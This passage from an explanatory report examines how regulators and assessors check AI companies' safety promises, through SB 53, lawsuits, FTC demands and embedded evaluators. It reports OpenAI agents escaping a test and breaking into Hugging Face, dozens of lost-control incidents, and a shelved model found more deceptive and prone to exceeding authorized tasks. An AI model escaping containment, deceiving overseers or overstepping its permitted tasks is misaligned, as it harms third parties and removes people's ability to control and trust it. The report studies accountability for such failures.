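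The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Legislators cut the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exemption during debate on the bill, according to a California Assembly analysis. They also dropped a requirement to publish risk assessments of models that companies use internally. The state's emergency office now receives confidential summaries instead.

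### An alleged breach: GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its framework, and therefore SB 53, by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, the first OpenAI model to reach the "high" level of cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project argued that at this level the framework required safeguards against a model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

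According to Nolan, OpenAI responded that these safeguards are necessary only when high cybersecurity risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed the model lacked this ability. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with the model. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, replied that he had read the documents and found no ambiguity.

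OpenAI published its reading of the rule when it released the model that would have failed the stricter reading, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI had always understood the rule that way. Internal documents dated before the model was tested could settle this, and an investigator should ask for them first.

Even on OpenAI's reading, the rule is hard to check. The company says it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relies on substitute tests and expert judgment. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped rankings for completing tasks autonomously. This makes OpenAI's conclusion less certain but doesn't show it was wrong, since a model can lead a ranking and still fall short of whatever level the framework meant.

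The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. The breach is an allegation, which OpenAI disputes.

### California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack

According to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, SB 53 did not cover the July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, calls this a mistake. SB 53 targets catastrophes that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, whereas the agents accessed five customer datasets.

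California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November under two older laws. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on its law of public nuisance, which protects rights that a community shares. The two laws suit different harms. OpenAI's agents would probably have attacked Hugging Face whatever the company had told the public, so its assurances were probably not a but-for cause of the attack. But the assurances may have influenced customers whom no agent hacked.

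Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran such experiments under strict control and constant oversight. He also claims that in the weeks before the attack, the company missed or ignored signs that agents had already escaped. OpenAI says it learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face. If that is right, the company's monitoring failed to meet the first requirement of a human check, which is to notice the error.

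OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to the allegations in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The gap justifies questions but does not by itself prove deception. An investigator would need to know how OpenAI defined an incident for each figure, when it compiled each one, and whether it implied that the 27 were the full total.

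Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had since published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. The fact that the whole industry shares the problem might excuse OpenAI for not solving it, but would not excuse the company for telling people the problem was under control, if it did that.

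Bonta wants court orders, any profits from the alleged violations, and $2,500 from each of the two OpenAI defendants for every proven violation. The total depends heavily on how the court counts violations. One misleading web page would cost each defendant $2,500 if the court treats it as a single violation, and $2.5 million if the court counts a violation for each of 1,000 customers who read it. No court has ruled on the allegations.

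Florida also sued OpenAI in June, accusing it of concealing ChatGPT's risks. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* describes the case as the first of its kind by a state. In November, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the Unfair Competition Law (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026).

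### The FTC's inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic

The FTC began investigating AI companies in the summer of 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Ruberry (2026) reports in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* that the inquiry became public on 30 September, one day after technology leaders signed a self-regulatory accord at the White House.

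On 14 October, the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena it uses to gather evidence before a possible lawsuit. According to a source quoted in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026), each demand was more than 50 pages long and asked for marketing materials and documents about security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The FTC can use the marketing materials and incident records to compare what a company told customers on a given day with what its staff knew.

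The FTC is using its power to investigate unfair or deceptive practices. It may have trouble applying the deception test it applied to Workado to a safety framework, since few people read one before subscribing to a chatbot. The agency would have a stronger case if the same assurance appeared on a sales page. It could also call a practice unfair without finding any false statement.

OpenAI replied that it would "engage constructively with the FTC". Early reports contained no statement from Anthropic, but the company later warned potential investors that the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models. Companies have to warn investors about such risks, so the warning is not an admission. On 26 October, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that individuals at other AI companies had received similar demands (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding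 Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). The FTC has not announced a finding that either company deceived anyone.

### Anthropic's pause and OpenAI's shelved model

Companies can also withdraw a promise openly. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to pause if its safeguards were inadequate for its models. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that stopping would not help anyone while competitors continued. The company also argued that if careful developers pause, the least careful ones set the pace. Time reported that Anthropic would now delay development if its leaders believed both that the company was ahead of its competitors and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

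The argument about competitors is serious, but Anthropic already had competitors when it made the commitment. Someone who read the policy in 2024 could fairly have assumed the company had taken them into account. The new condition is also much harder for outsiders to check, because Anthropic's leaders judge both parts of it.

Withdrawing a commitment does not show that it was a lie. An investigator would need evidence that Anthropic never meant to keep it, or that the company broke it while it was still in force. Someone who joined Anthropic because of the commitment may have good reason to feel let down, even if the company meant it at the time.

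On 18 November, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement that calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Its signers accuse the company of racing to build self-improving AI while warning others about it, and the organizers also cite the February change. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) lists signers who disagree about much else, from safety researchers to people who want AI development to go faster. The organizers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. But the statement mainly criticizes Anthropic's conduct. It could be right even if everything the company currently tells the public is true, since a developer can accurately describe a dangerous plan.

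OpenAI applied its own standard before a release when, in September 2026, it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorized to do. OpenAI had gone ahead with the sycophantic GPT-4o update a year earlier despite its testers' doubts.

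Shelving a nearly finished model is expensive, so it is better evidence that a developer applies its safety standard than any sentence in a framework. But this was only one decision, and OpenAI made it two months after the Hugging Face attack, with regulators watching. Reuters did not report what result the model needed or whether OpenAI had set that threshold before running the tests. With those details, outsiders could check whether GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, passed the tests that its predecessor had failed.

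### Whether enforcement makes companies promise less

If regulators punish broken promises, companies have a reason to promise less. Suppose one developer promises to run twelve named tests before every release, and another promises to "test appropriately". Both run eleven tests. Only the first has clearly broken its framework, and it could owe up to $1 million under SB 53. Its lawyers will probably advise it to use the second developer's vaguer wording the next year.

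Once the first developer removes the named tests from its framework, its managers can drop the slowest three without telling anyone, and outsiders no longer know what to ask for. This weakens the usual reply that vague promises protect nobody and the public therefore loses little when a company switches to one. The reply is right about the second developer, because nobody could ever prove that it tested inappropriately.

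Anthropic withdrew its commitment less than two months after SB 53 took effect, but it cited competition rather than fear of penalties, so the case doesn't settle the argument.

Preventing vague promises is a better solution than enforcing promises weakly. SB 53 helps by requiring every large developer to address the same ten subjects, but a developer could perhaps cover some of them in a sentence each. Regulators could require developers to name a test and a threshold for each serious risk. Tests go out of date quickly, however, and Ziosi warns that acting too early can entrench policies that don't work. Regulators could let developers replace a test if they publish the old and new results together. The attorney general could also seek a much smaller penalty from a company that finds and reports its own breach, so that the developer with the twelve tests has less to fear from naming them.

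### Outside assessors

Someone also has to check whether a company ran the tests it promised. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to its own staff's. *An update on independent evaluators* compares them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

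OpenAI followed in mid-November, reaching agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which it describes in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask assessors to delay publication.

These arrangements improve on a company's own account of itself, since an assessor on site can ask questions that the company did not choose. But the comparison with bank examiners is too generous, because examiners work for the government and have legal powers, while these assessors are there because the companies invited them.

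The limits on publication also matter. If an assessor finds a serious fault before a release and the report comes out a month later, customers learn about it too late to choose another product. A broken promise that falls just outside the agreed scope can go unreported. Assessors could reduce both problems by publishing the date they reported each finding to the company and a list of what they asked to see but did not get.

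SB 53 does not fill the gap. It requires a large developer to state the extent to which outside evaluators took part in assessing a model, but as the law is worded, the developer could answer that none did.

### Rewriting the insurer's promise

The invented insurer promises that "a trained adjuster reviews every refusal". This promise assigns the review to a person and covers every case, and many safety frameworks do less. But it doesn't specify what a review involves, how anyone would measure it, what record the insurer keeps or what happens if nobody does the review. A version that customers and regulators could check might read as follows.

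| Part of the promise | Invented wording |
|---|---|
| Who does what | "A trained adjuster, who can overrule our software, reads your documents and writes down a reason for the decision." |
| In which cases | "This happens before we send any refusal, whatever the amount." |
| Measured how | "Every three months, an outside auditor hides 100 known errors among our adjusters' files. They must catch at least 80." |
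| With which record | "We log each review, send you the adjuster's reason, and publish the test results." |
| What happens on failure | "If nobody reviewed your refusal, we will review it within five days and pay you £50. If our adjusters fail the test, we will recheck every refusal since they last passed." |

The insurer could not honestly publish this until it had improved its human check, because its adjusters catch only 25 errors in 100.

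The insurer would also need to aim higher than 80%. Adjusters whose true catch rate was exactly 80% would fail nearly half of the tests by bad luck. To pass at least 19 times out of 20, they would need a true rate of about 86%. The insurer's lawyers might therefore ask for a lower threshold. It would be reasonable to negotiate that with a regulator, since everyone could see the number.

Even adjusters who catch 80% of errors would let 80 wrong refusals through each year. The affected customers would have no claim for a broken promise of review, but the insurer would still owe them the money under their policies.

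The £50 payment for each skipped review makes skipping reviews more expensive than doing them. In the seeded test, nobody opened 30 of the 100 files. At that rate, the insurer would skip 600 of its 2,000 reviews a year and owe £30,000. Doing those reviews at 15 minutes each would take 150 hours, so the insurer would pay £200 for each hour of work it avoided. The insurer should use its logs to pay customers automatically, because a customer who believes that an adjuster read her file has no reason to ask for the money.
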